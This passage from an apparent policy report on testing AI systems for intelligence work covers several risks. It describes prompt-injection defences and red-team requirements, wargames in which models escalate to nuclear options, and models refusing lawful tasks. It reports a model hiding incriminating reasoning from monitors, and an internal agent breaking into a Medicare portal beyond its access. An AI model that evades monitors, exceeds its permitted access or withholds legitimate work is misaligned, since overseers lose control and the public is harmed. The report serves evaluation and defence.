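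This rule makes the system less useful, because an agent's value lies in reading messages and acting on them. A compromise is to split the work between two models. The first reads the supplier's email and can return only an order number, a date and a quantity. The second, which never sees the email, updates the order. An attacker could still get a false date through, but couldn't use the email to make the second model send out the depot's records. The drawback is that any other information in the email is lost, such as a remark that the bridge to the depot has closed.

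Requiring human approval for risky actions keeps more of that flexibility, but every approval takes time. The agent that the GenAI Task Force built with the 101st Airborne would save much less than 85 hours if someone had to check each step. It makes sense to require approval only for actions that are hard to undo, such as deleting records or sending anything outside the agency.

Limits on tools do little to protect a system that only writes summaries, because the harm is in the text itself. If a captured document causes the model to leave out a warning, no software rule will detect the omission. Asking a second model to check the summary may help, but the high transfer rates suggest that the same text could mislead both. A better check is to rerun the question several times, leaving out a different document each time, and see whether the main judgement changes. This multiplies the computing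 needed, so an agency might do it only for important judgements. Removing a genuine report from a single well-placed source would also change the judgement, but an analyst should want to know about that dependence anyway.

For agents, the evidence favours relying first on limits to what they can do and second on training. An agency can verify that a software rule stops an agent from sending files outside, but it can only estimate how often a model will resist being misled. Summaries have no equally firm protection, so the agency has to rely more on the model's training and on checks against other sources.

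### A requirement for hostile conditions

The requirement below separates actions that software can block from text that only the model controls. To test the actions, testers issue the commands themselves in place of the model, which shows what would happen if an attack succeeded completely. The agency then doesn't need thousands of tries to estimate how often attacks would succeed.

The 10% limit in the fourth clause is demanding. Attackers beat Claude Opus 4.5 in 35% of scenarios, after an average of about 320 attempts at each. As before, the figures are illustrative.

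1. Before testing, the agency lists the actions, disclosures and false statements that would do serious harm, and states what an opponent can reach and how many tries to assume.
2. Testers independent of the vendor attack the complete system. They know its defences and may change their attacks after each failure. They report success for each harmful outcome after 1, 10 and 100 tries, and count every attempt.
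3. Testers take the model's place and try to send data outside the agency, delete records, and open files that the user may not see. The surrounding software blocks every attempt or holds it for human approval.
4. For false or incomplete text, attackers succeed within 100 tries in at most 10% of at least 50 scenarios drawn from the agency's own work.
5. While the model's input contains text from outside the agency, the system has no more permissions than the author of that text would have.
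6. Testers add one false report to a copy of the document collection. When a main judgement depends on that report alone, the system says so in at least 95% of cases.
7. The vendor identifies who trained the model, who has modified it since, and where any additional training data came from. The agency confirms that the files it received match the ones it tested.
8. With all defences on, the system completes at least 90% of the legitimate tasks that it completes with them off, including tasks based on orders, forms and hostile messages.

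## Does it give the same judgement each time, without a built-in slant?

A system can change its judgement even when nobody is trying to mislead it. Two officers may ask it the same question and never learn that they got different answers. Consistency means giving the same judgement when someone repeats a question or changes it only in ways that shouldn't matter. A slant is a lean in one direction that the evidence doesn't justify, and it can be harder to notice than inconsistency because a slanted system may give everyone the same answer.

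### Asking the same thing again

Testers can repeat a question word for word, reword it, translate it, or put it to a new version of the model.

A model can give different answers to the same prompt because its output is partly random. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, and lowering it makes repeated runs more alike. But when two answers are almost equally likely, a small change of wording can still change which one the model gives, and nearly everyone who uses the new wording will then get the changed answer.

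*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Shrivastava and colleagues in which rewording a prompt, or running the same prompt again, changed the models' decisions in a military crisis simulation. It also cites Touchent's finding that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when told to reason in Japanese instead of English. An allied officer who works in another language might therefore get different advice from the same system.

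ICD 203 already requires analysts to make clear how new information or different reasoning led to a changed judgement, and ODNI wants even a daily crisis report to note any change. If a judgement changes only because the vendor updated the model, the update is neither new information nor reasoning that a reader can assess. The directive also says agencies should bring significant differences between their judgements to customers' attention. If two agencies differ only because each ran the model once and got a different answer, customers will look for a disagreement about evidence when there isn't one.

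A system can be consistent and still be wrong. One that always calls a missile test unlikely will mislead its readers before every test. A changed judgement isn't always a fault either, since a good new report should change it. Small changes can also look larger than they are when put into words. Under ICD 203, a probability of 79% is "likely" and one of 81% is "very likely", so testers should compare the numbers as well as the words.

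### Counting agreement

Suppose a tester runs one question 20 times, and the system answers "likely" in 14 runs and "unlikely" in 6. There are 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 ways to pick two of the runs. In 14 × 13 / 2 = 91 of these pairs both answers are "likely", and in 6 × 5 / 2 = 15 both are "unlikely". Two runs picked at random therefore agree 106/190, or 56%, of the time. In general, if nₖ of N runs give answer k:

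Agreement = Σₖ nₖ(nₖ − 1) / (N(N − 1))

A vendor could honestly call the same result 70% consistent, because 14 of the 20 runs gave the most common answer, "likely". A stricter tester who picked five runs at random would find all five agreeing only 13% of the time. A contract therefore has to specify which measure applies. Twenty runs is also a small sample, so the system's true rate of answering "likely" could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 88%.

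Agreement can also be high simply because one answer is common. A system that ignored the question and answered "unlikely" at random 90% of the time would agree with itself 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the disagreement between runs with what chance would produce, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. But when almost every answer is the same, alpha can be low even though the runs agree. When Jensen and colleagues asked whether various states should seek nuclear weapons, DeepSeek's five runs matched on practically every prompt, yet its alpha was about 0. Testers should therefore report both the agreement rate and alpha.

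A rewording test also needs a baseline for how often the judgement changes when the text stays the same. In the worked case, two runs of identical text disagree 44% of the time, so a difference between one run of each wording could easily be chance. The tester should run each wording 20 times and compare the counts. A change from 14–6 to 6–14 would be fair evidence that the wording matters, since chance alone would produce a gap that big less than 3% of the time.

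The software could also run each question five times and report the majority answer. With a true split of 70–30, two majority answers would agree about 73% of the time, which is better but still not good. Showing the analyst the split would take fewer resources and be more honest, because a majority answer hides how close the question was.

### Three kinds of slant

A model may agree too readily with its user. Many developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often like to hear that they are right. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering. In an intelligence agency, an official who asks "Isn't it clear that the sanctions are working?" could get a higher probability than a colleague who asks neutrally about the same documents. ICD 203 forbids analysts to shape an assessment to serve a particular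 audience or policy. It also gives them an ombuds to hear complaints about politicisation, but a model that gives way to a user won't make such a complaint. Testers measure this slant by stating one opinion in the prompt, then the opposite, and seeing how far the probability moves.

A model has a political or national lean if it treats similar conduct differently depending on who is responsible. For example, if an ally and a rival each move a brigade to a border, the model might call the ally's move an exercise and the rival's a provocation. Jensen and colleagues cite a study based on United Nations Security Council records, in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. A Western agency may easily miss a lean that matches its own, although ICD 203's objectivity standard requires analysts to use techniques that reveal and reduce bias. Such a lean gives the agency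 a poor sense of how a rival government sees events. Hou and Lax (2026), in *Large Language Models and Defense Strategy*, a literature review from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, add that biased outputs could strain alliances.

A model's domestic political lean also matters to buyers, partly because NSPM-11, the US presidential memorandum of June 2026 on AI in national security agencies, bans ideological bias. Opinion questionnaires are a weak test of political lean. Jensen and colleagues cite research in which models' answers to opinion surveys changed with the wording and format, and became closer to random when researchers shuffled the options. A single questionnaire might therefore find a lean that disappears when someone reorders the answers. Testers will learn more from pairs of realistic tasks that differ only in the party or country involved.

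The remaining slant is a preference for escalation or for restraint. Under ICD 203, a preference for a particular policy must not influence judgements, and this applies equally to both. This slant is the hardest to measure, because nobody knows for certain what the right response to a crisis is, but it is also the one that researchers have studied most in military settings.

### The crisis experiments

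In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) put models in charge of invented nations in a wargame. Their policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (Stanford HAI, 2024), reports that all five models escalated in some form, in patterns that were hard to predict, and in some cases used nuclear weapons. The models are now far out of date, so the study matters mainly because of the experiments that followed it.

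In *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, asked models to advise real countries. The models advised the United States and the United Kingdom most often to threaten or use force. When given only two options, no model recommended force to China, India or Russia more than half the time.

The 2026 nuclear benchmark, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, tests consistency much more carefully. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about how far a state should escalate in a crisis. The options are no escalation, the threat or use of conventional force, and the threat or use of nuclear force. The team changed the country and added sentences to the scenarios to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in a new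 random order each time.

| Model | All five runs agree | Runs mix nuclear and non-nuclear options |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 72% | 13% |
| ERNIE 4.5 | 49% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 47% | 21% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36% | 20% |
| GLM-4.7 | 31% | 34% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 42% |
| All models | 43% | 24% |

The 43% figure for escalation makes the models look somewhat less consistent than they are, because it counts a run that threatens conventional force and one that uses it as a disagreement. In 53% of prompts, all five runs stayed within the same broad tier (no escalation, conventional or nuclear). But in 11% of prompts, the same model recommended both no escalation and a nuclear option. Option order doesn't explain much of the inconsistency, since models chose each of the five positions between 17% and 23% of the time,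 close to the expected 20%.

The models chose to use nuclear weapons in under 2% of responses but threatened to in 8% to 22%. GLM and DeepSeek made the most nuclear threats and were also the least consistent. About 78% of DeepSeek's nuclear answers came from prompts where it chose something else in other runs, which means much of its apparent hawkishness is inconsistency. But a consistent model can still choose nuclear use. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and chose no escalation most often, yet it also chose nuclear use most often (1.9%).

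Models' choices varied widely with the country in the scenario. On average, they chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use 31% of the time for North Korea, 20% for Pakistan and 10% for the United States, the lowest rate. This looks like the reverse of the 2025 benchmark, where the United States was among the countries that models most often advised to escalate. But the two studies tested different models and different kinds of force, so a buyer can't simply conclude that models are hawkish or dovish on America's behalf.

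Jensen and colleagues decline to call these differences bias. Pakistan threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack. China has a policy of no first use, which the models cited in a quarter of the China responses that the team read closely. A good adviser should know these things. But a model drawing on stereotypes could produce the same numbers as one drawing on doctrine, and the benchmark can't distinguish between them.

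The team also added sentences that said the situation endangered the state's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike as a possible response. This increased nuclear choices by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek, 4.2 for GPT-5.2 and 4.1 for GLM. Part of the increase could be reasonable, because a threat to survival is new information, but mentioning a strike is more like a leading question. The team tested the sentences together, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

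Multiple-choice questions are also a poor test of advice. When the researchers reran a sample of prompts with "None of the above" as an option, models chose it in 19% of escalation responses. In arms control, they chose it 14 times out of 24 and proposed conditional cooperation each time. Human experts also disagree with one another, and perhaps with their own answers a month later, but the benchmark has no results from human staff to compare with the 43%.

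### What a game between models can show

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) produced the most alarming headlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

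Across 21 games, no model chose any of the eight concessions available. GPT-5.2 reached the threshold for tactical nuclear use in 17% of games without a deadline and in every game with one. Its win rate was 0% without a deadline and 75% with one. Payne suggests that training on human ratings made the model reluctant to escalate but didn't rule escalation out, and that time pressure can overcome this reluctance. He notes that the deadlines were built into particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the scenarios' other details.

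The best-known figure, 95%, needs care because it is reported in two ways. Payne writes that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games, while King's College London's press release, *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, says that models threatened nuclear strikes in 95% of scenarios. Payne's count includes every action at or above a certain point on the scale, including threats of strategic strikes, so some of the 95% may be games in which nobody fired a nuclear weapon. The simulation also made some actions more aggressive by accident. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice this way, having chosen something less extreme each time, while Gemini chose all-out war once.

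The rules of the game make these results hard to apply to real advice. The side that acted more aggressively gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a large enough territorial lead won the game. Models could see the outcomes of earlier turns, so they had good reason to escalate and almost none to concede. The instructions also gave them characters to play, including a leader who was unpredictable, tolerant of risk and fond of dramatic gestures. A model that plays him boldly may be following its instructions well, and might give a cautious minister quite different advice.

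Payne anticipates the objection that Cold War cues primed the models. He replies that every model played both sides and kept its own style, and that the models behaved very differently when given identical briefings. This is a good argument that the models differ, but it doesn't show that they would escalate as much under rules that didn't reward escalation.

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that wargames are meant to study human judgement, and games between models don't show how people would fight a nuclear war. They find the models' escalation unsurprising. Strategists have written far more about threats and resolve than about backing down, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons because deterrence depends on it. A model trained on this material learns what governments say in public but not their private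 doubts. The explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it without access to the training data.

Payne's claim is narrower than the headlines. "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos," he told Axios in *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), but models already advise human strategists and shape their discussions. He is right, so model behaviour matters even if the games aren't evidence about human behaviour. But an adviser's influence depends on how people respond to the advice. Jensen and colleagues cite a wargame about a US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than national-security experts, but this comparison doesn't show what people do with a model's help. To find out, researchers would have to give officers the same crisis with and without a model's advice and compare their decisions.

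The games are more useful for finding conditions that change a model's behaviour. A buyer who tested GPT-5.2 only in scenarios without deadlines would have thought it reliably restrained, but real crises have deadlines. The games also include one measure with a right answer, the accuracy of each model's predictions about its opponent. On a scale that ends at 1,000, GPT-5.2's forecasts were on average 43 points too low, so it expected opponents to be milder than they were. Gemini erred by 55 points in the other direction, and Claude by only 6. For an intelligence agency, a consistent forecasting error may matter more than the strategies the model tends to choose.

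Even a mild slant could also do more harm in a model than in a person. A headquarters usually has both hawks and doves, and their leanings partly cancel out. But if they all consult the same model, they all get advice with the same slant.

### When the model refuses

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but some lawful military and intelligence work looks dangerous. An analyst may need a translation of a captured bomb-making manual or a summary of an extremist's speeches. Refusing such a task is a failure, and testers can measure the share of lawful tasks that the system refuses. They should also count partial refusals, such as a translation that leaves out the threats. These do more damage because the analyst may not realise that anything is missing.

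There is little public evidence on refusals. In the nuclear benchmark, refusals were rare for every model. GLM, the model that most often failed to give a valid answer, refused only five times in about 47,600 responses. So models will readily discuss nuclear strategy. But the scenarios contain no technical information about weapons or tactics, so the results are weak evidence of how models would handle the bomb-making manual.

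Refusals come partly from training and partly from suppliers' terms of use. At the time of the 2024 wargame study, suppliers banned military use of their models. The case for some limits is still fairly strong. A supplier knows more than its customers about where a model fails, and may see that a use is unsafe before any law or regulation covers it. A model that refuses certain tasks also gives some protection if an insider or a thief gets hold of an account. And if agencies bought whichever model refused least, they might also be choosing models that are more likely to recommend force. Jensen and colleagues worry about this, and warn against using their results as a procurement list.

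The case against suppliers building limits into their models is that governments, unlike companies, answer to voters and courts for their use of force. A supplier in another country may not share the agency's interests. A model also has no access to the warrant or order that makes a task lawful, so it has to judge the request by how it looks. Strict limits may also push agencies towards open-weight models, which anyone can modify and attackers can compromise more easily.

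An agency can plan around a limit more easily if it is written in a contract than if it is trained into the model. The agency can read a contract and argue about its terms, as the Pentagon and Anthropic have done. It can discover a trained refusal only when the model refuses a request, possibly in the middle of a crisis, and the next version may refuse different things. Payne's results suggest that trained restraint isn't a dependable safeguard either, if a deadline can overcome it. Suppliers who want a firm limit should put it in the contract, and agencies should measure the trained refusals that remain.

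### A requirement for steady and even-handed judgement

Solomon's *Regulating LLMs in Warfare* proposes testing military models for escalation in structured simulations and suspending any that fail. Failure is hard to define, however, because there is no correct rate of escalation. The requirement below instead limits how much the advice may change for bad reasons. A question reaches the required 90% agreement when 19 of 20 runs give the same answer. An agency would set its own figures.

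1. Before testing, the agency lists the changes that must not affect a judgement, such as rewording, translation, the order of documents and the user's opinion, and those that should, such as new evidence.
2. Testers run at least 200 questions from the agency's own work 20 times each. Two runs of the same question agree at least 90% of the time on average. Testers report the results for each question and the chance-corrected score.
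3. When a change on the first list is made to a question, the most common answer over 20 runs stays the same for at least 95% of questions.
4. When the user states an opinion and then its opposite, with the same documents, the average probability moves by at most 5 percentage points.
5. Testers swap the countries or parties in at least 100 cases where a panel of analysts agrees that the swap shouldn't matter. The average probability again moves by at most 5 points.
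6. A system that advises on crises presents at least one option that lowers tension, with its costs. Testers run each scenario with and without a deadline, and a panel of officers reviews every case where the main recommendation changes.
7. When repeated runs disagree on a major judgement, the system shows the user the split.
8. The system completes at least 98% of a set of lawful tasks that the agency's lawyers have approved. It states every refusal openly, including partial ones.
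9. The agency repeats these tests before it accepts a new model version, and tells readers when a standing judgement has changed only because the model did.

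## Can its work be reconstructed afterwards?

When a judgement turns out to be wrong, or changes for no obvious reason, someone has to find out how that happened. A system is auditable if an independent reviewer can establish afterwards what it received, what it did and which version did it. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, distinguish this from accountability, which means deciding whether the system followed the rules and who is responsible if it didn't. They argue that accountability requires auditability, because nobody can fairly assign blame for events they can't reconstruct.

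### Three meanings of "auditable"

Vendors and officials use the word for three different things:

- a record of what went into the system, what it did and what came out;
- a replay, in which someone runs the same request again and gets the same output;
- an explanation of why the model answered as it did.

Keeping a record is ordinary engineering, and the main obstacles are cost and secrecy. Replay is partly achievable, under conditions that many commercial services don't meet. Explanation is still an open research problem. A vendor who promises "full auditability" may be able to deliver only the record, so a buyer should ask about records, replay and explanation separately.

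McMahon uses the related word "replicability" differently. He wants citations that let an analyst go back to the documents and recreate the finding. This requires sound citations, but the model doesn't have to give the same output each time.

### What a useful record holds

Many organisations already have most of the records they need to reconstruct a model's work, but keep them in different places. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bank whose chatbot recommended a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later found unsuitable. To investigate, the bank has to know which model version was live that day, which instructions it had and who approved them. In practice this information is often scattered across configuration files, engineers' tracking tools and email threads. In the paper's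 other example, a clinic suspects that a note-drafting assistant has delayed follow-up of abnormal test results. The clinic also needs to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any changes, which a log of the model alone wouldn't contain.

The same applies to intelligence work. Suppose an overnight analyst asks a system to summarise reporting on a foreign naval base. The morning brief states that two missile boats have left port, and an official sends a patrol ship to look for them. By evening the official learns that the boats never moved and wants to know what went wrong.

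| Field | What investigators find | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| User | The overnight analyst, who had access to all the relevant reports | Who asked, and what could they see? |
| Prompt | "Summarise overnight departures from the base" | Did the question suggest an answer? |
| System instructions | Keep summaries under 100 words | Did the agency's own instructions contribute? |
| Model version and settings | The same as in the previous month | Had anything changed? |
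| Retrieved passages | A cable reporting that the boats were preparing to leave | Did the model have the right evidence? |
| Tool calls | A search for later reports timed out, and the system didn't repeat it | What did it look for and fail to find? |
| Output | "Two missile boats were preparing to leave and may have left" | What did the model write? |
| Human edits | The analyst shortened this to "Two missile boats have left" | Who introduced the error? |
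| Final use | The morning brief, which went to six offices | Who relied on it and needs a correction? |

The false statement came from the analyst's edit. The failed search also mattered, because a later report placed the boats still at their moorings. If the agency had kept only the prompt and the final brief, investigators would probably have blamed the model, and replacing it would have fixed neither problem. But the record doesn't show why the model added "may have left", a possibility the cable didn't mention.

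A log can be long and still useless. Nian and colleagues give the example of one that records each time an agent queried a database, but not the query or the result. They also prove that if a log leaves out a field that a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the system broke the rule, however many other events it contains. For example, if an agency requires a second analyst to approve every summary before release, but the software doesn't record approvals, a reviewer can't tell whether analysts followed the rule. An agency should therefore write down the rules it will want to check before choosing which fields to log.

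The record should also include failed and blocked attempts. In another of their examples, an agent tries to send an email, a policy check stops it, and the agent rewrites the message and gets a person to approve the new version. A reviewer who sees only the email that was sent can't tell whether the agent corrected an honest mistake or found a way around the check.

Agents that work for hours need records at more points, because they store notes for themselves and condense their own history when it gets too long. If the system recorded each time information moved, an auditor could trace a forbidden action back through the agent's notes to the untrusted web page that prompted it, according to *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The auditor could also see that a rule disappeared when the software condensed the agent's history. The paper estimates, for illustration, that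 a run with a thousand such events would produce about half a megabyte of audit records, assuming 512 bytes per event, enough for labels and times but not for the documents themselves.

No common score exists yet for comparing products on any of this. Maxwell Air Force Base's *Trust But Verify* (2026) summarises a US Air Force paper that found gaps in how existing tests assess transparency and accountability and proposed new measures, including an "Attribution Traceability Score".

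### Protecting the record

The people with the most to lose from an investigation may be able to edit the log. Nian and colleagues rank protection against tampering on four levels. At the lowest level, anyone with access can change an entry without leaving a trace. At the second, new entries can be added, but nobody can delete or reorder old ones.

The third level uses hashes, which are short fingerprints that software computes from a text. Even a tiny change to the text produces a different hash. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Someone who controls the whole log could still recompute every later hash. At the top level, digital signatures let an outsider verify the entries without trusting the system that made them. An agency could also have another office keep a daily copy of the latest hash.

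In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, too little for a user to notice. But few products do this, and only two of the approaches they surveyed had any tamper-evident or cryptographic protection. A scan of six prominent open-source projects found 617 security problems.

### Why the same request can give a different answer

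Investigators may also want to run the request again. One obstacle is that a model chooses its words partly at random. The randomness comes from a formula that starts from a number called a seed, so in principle an engineer who knows the seed can repeat every choice. Setting the temperature to zero removes the random choice, because the model then always takes the most probable next piece of text.

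A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness from its output. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, engineers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at this setting. They got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 began with the same 102 tokens (words or parts of words), after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

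The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can affect the result. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. To save time, a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds numbers. If two words are almost equally probable, the difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that word may change too. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server was.

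Storing earlier calculations has a similar effect. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) sent requests one at a time, so that other traffic couldn't interfere. Repeated runs matched exactly with storage off, but the answer could change with it on, because reusing stored results changes how much the server calculates at once. The study also cites research in which changing only the software that runs the model moved benchmark scores by up to 16.6 points. A test result from the vendor's servers may therefore not hold on an agency's own network, even with an identical model.

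For agents, a small difference in wording can lead to a different action. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a data agent that searches for records marked "active" in one run and "active" or "pending" in another. The two searches return different results, so the agent may do something different next. They also point out that fixing the random seed doesn't stop a web page or a database from changing between runs.

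| Cause of the difference | What an agency can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice of words | Record the settings and the seed | Commercial services may promise only their best efforts |
| Other requests on the server | Use software that adds in the same order whatever the load | Slower answers, and the supplier has to offer it |
| Stored calculations | Turn the storage off | Slower answers |
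| A new model version | Name the exact version in the contract and keep its files where possible | Suppliers retire old versions |
| Changed documents or web pages | Save what the model received | An agent that makes a new search during the replay has no saved result to read |

Fixing the version and the settings therefore solves only part of the problem, but full repeatability is possible. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the calculations so that load no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers matched. In a separate speed test, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. The slowdown can be worse on a shared server. *LLM-42* (2026) found that when one request out of eleven needed repeatable output, the speed of the whole group fell by 56%. An agency that hosts its own model can choose to accept the slower speed, since open-source programs such as SGLang offer a repeatable mode,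 which LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes. But the agency has to use this mode for the original work, because switching it on after a dispute begins won't recreate an answer that the system gave in its ordinary mode.

Most investigations don't need an exact repeat, because the record already contains the original output. It is more useful to test whether the system would make the same mistake again. Investigators can run the naval summary 20 times from the saved passages and count how often "may have left" appears. If it appears once, the mistake is an occasional slip, but if it appears 18 times, the system has a fault that probably affects other summaries. They can then remove the word "departures" from the prompt and count again. Such replays work on any service that still offers the same model version.

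### Does the written reasoning explain the answer?

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, but this text may not accurately explain how they reached the answer. Researchers test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint added, such as a remark that an expert favours B. If the model switches to B, the hint evidently influenced it, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

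In a 2025 study from Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's did so 39% of the time. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites these results and reports a larger test of 12 open-weight models on 498 questions. The rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on a model's family and training than on its size. When the hint was somebody's suggested answer, the models acknowledged it 53.9% of the time. So if an official's opinion in the prompt sways a model's assessment, the reasoning may well not mention it.

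Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. He suspects that models suppress these acknowledgements in their answers. A simpler explanation is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, an agency that stores only the answers loses much of the evidence.

These percentages are rough. In Young's earlier work, three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave results that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. Exam questions with planted hints also differ greatly from intelligence analysis. But the results show that a model can write a plausible line of reasoning that omits something that changed its answer, which is reason enough not to accept the text as an explanation without other evidence.

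Even honest reasoning can be hard to interpret. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how much each step of a model's reasoning mattered by cutting the reasoning off after each step, letting the model finish 50 times, and counting how often it reached its original answer. In one geometry problem, the model twice stopped to check itself, in nearly the same words. One check made no difference, while the other raised the chance of reaching the original answer from about 52% to 94%. Other language models that read the reasoning identified the steps that mattered better than a simple baseline did, but fell well short of what was possible.

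The study used small models and maths problems, so its results may not carry over to larger systems. Its method could be useful to auditors, but a text with 300 steps would take 15,000 reruns, and these would only show which steps mattered, not whether they were right. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, translating a model's internal activity into words as the model writes, then training software to spot where the written reasoning departs from that activity. This is early research, and it needs access to the model's internals.

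Newer models may make the problem worse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers instructed it to avoid detection, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, but concludes that developers need ways of auditing a model beyond reading its reasoning. According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the company's chief scientist is "deeply worried" by the trend.

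There is still a good case for keeping a model's written reasoning. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that imperfect reasoning can remain very informative, and Du and colleagues cite findings that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to solve the problem. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers of agents record this reasoning, along with the plans an agent rejected. An investigator can use the reasoning as a lead, then test it by changing the input.

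McMahon wants intelligence agencies to adopt a US standard under which an explanation must correctly reflect how the system produced its output. Buyers currently have no reliable way to verify this, but the reader of an assessment mainly needs a good argument from the evidence to the judgement, which is easier to check. Human analysts don't fully know what led them to a conclusion either, and ICD 203 calls for clear argumentation, not an account of their thinking. An argument can be sound even if the model reached its answer another way. But a convincing argument could also conceal a slant in the model, so agencies still need the tests for slant.

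### Records that nobody reads

A case from Australia shows that a record achieves little by itself. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of the company's public models was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one health agency, then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from emails and texts that the government released to parliament.

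OpenAI had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions" of past runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on 10 September. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody noticed it for almost 36 hours. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said the investigation would also examine why the government's systems missed it, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

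The records seem to have been fairly good. Months afterwards, OpenAI could tell Services Australia that the agent had read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. It also said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records. But nobody had looked at the records in time. The agent was one its developer used internally, not one a government had bought, but an agency with thousands of AI agents would face the same problem.

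No staff could read billions of runs, so software has to pick out the ones that deserve attention. The Singapore Consensus recommends automatic alerts based on audit data. A simple rule that sends an alert whenever an agent creates a file on an outside server might have caught the Medicare breach the same day, although people will soon ignore a rule that fires too often. Someone with the authority to stop the agent also has to be on duty to receive the alert.

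### Secrecy, privacy and access

A log that contains secret passages is also secret. It may be even more sensitive than the documents, because a foreign service could use a list of every question an agency has asked to learn what the agency knows, suspects and worries about. One sensible arrangement is to keep the prompts, passages and outputs in a tightly restricted store, and to keep a separate log of times, versions, approvals and document numbers that most reviewers can read. With that log alone, reviewers could check whether many rules were followed. Even document numbers can reveal something, so this log also needs protection.

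Nian and colleagues treat privacy as a limit on how an organisation designs its records, not as part of auditability. In practice, privacy and auditability can conflict. Analysts may stop asking awkward questions if their supervisors can browse every prompt. The stored passages also contain names of people who have done nothing wrong, and an agency may have to delete those passages after a certain time. A tamper-evident log can allow deletion if its chain holds fingerprints of the passages instead of their text. The agency can then delete a passage and leave its fingerprint in place, so the chain stays intact. Somebody could still guess a short text, such as a name, by computing fingerprints for likely candidates. To prevent this, the agency can add a random number to the text before computing its fingerprint, then delete the number along with the text.

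How long to keep records depends on how late problems come to light. Under a 30-day limit, the Medicare records would have been deleted before OpenAI's review found the breach, and the problems in the bank and clinic examples also appeared months later. Storage is rarely a good reason to delete records early. If each of the 57 million prompts sent to GenAI.mil by May 2026 took up 50 kilobytes with its passages and answer, they would all fit on one hard drive, at less than 3 terabytes. Records of long-running agents would need much more space. It makes sense to keep the record behind an intelligence product for as long as later products rely on its judgement, because an error in an old assessment can survive in new ones.

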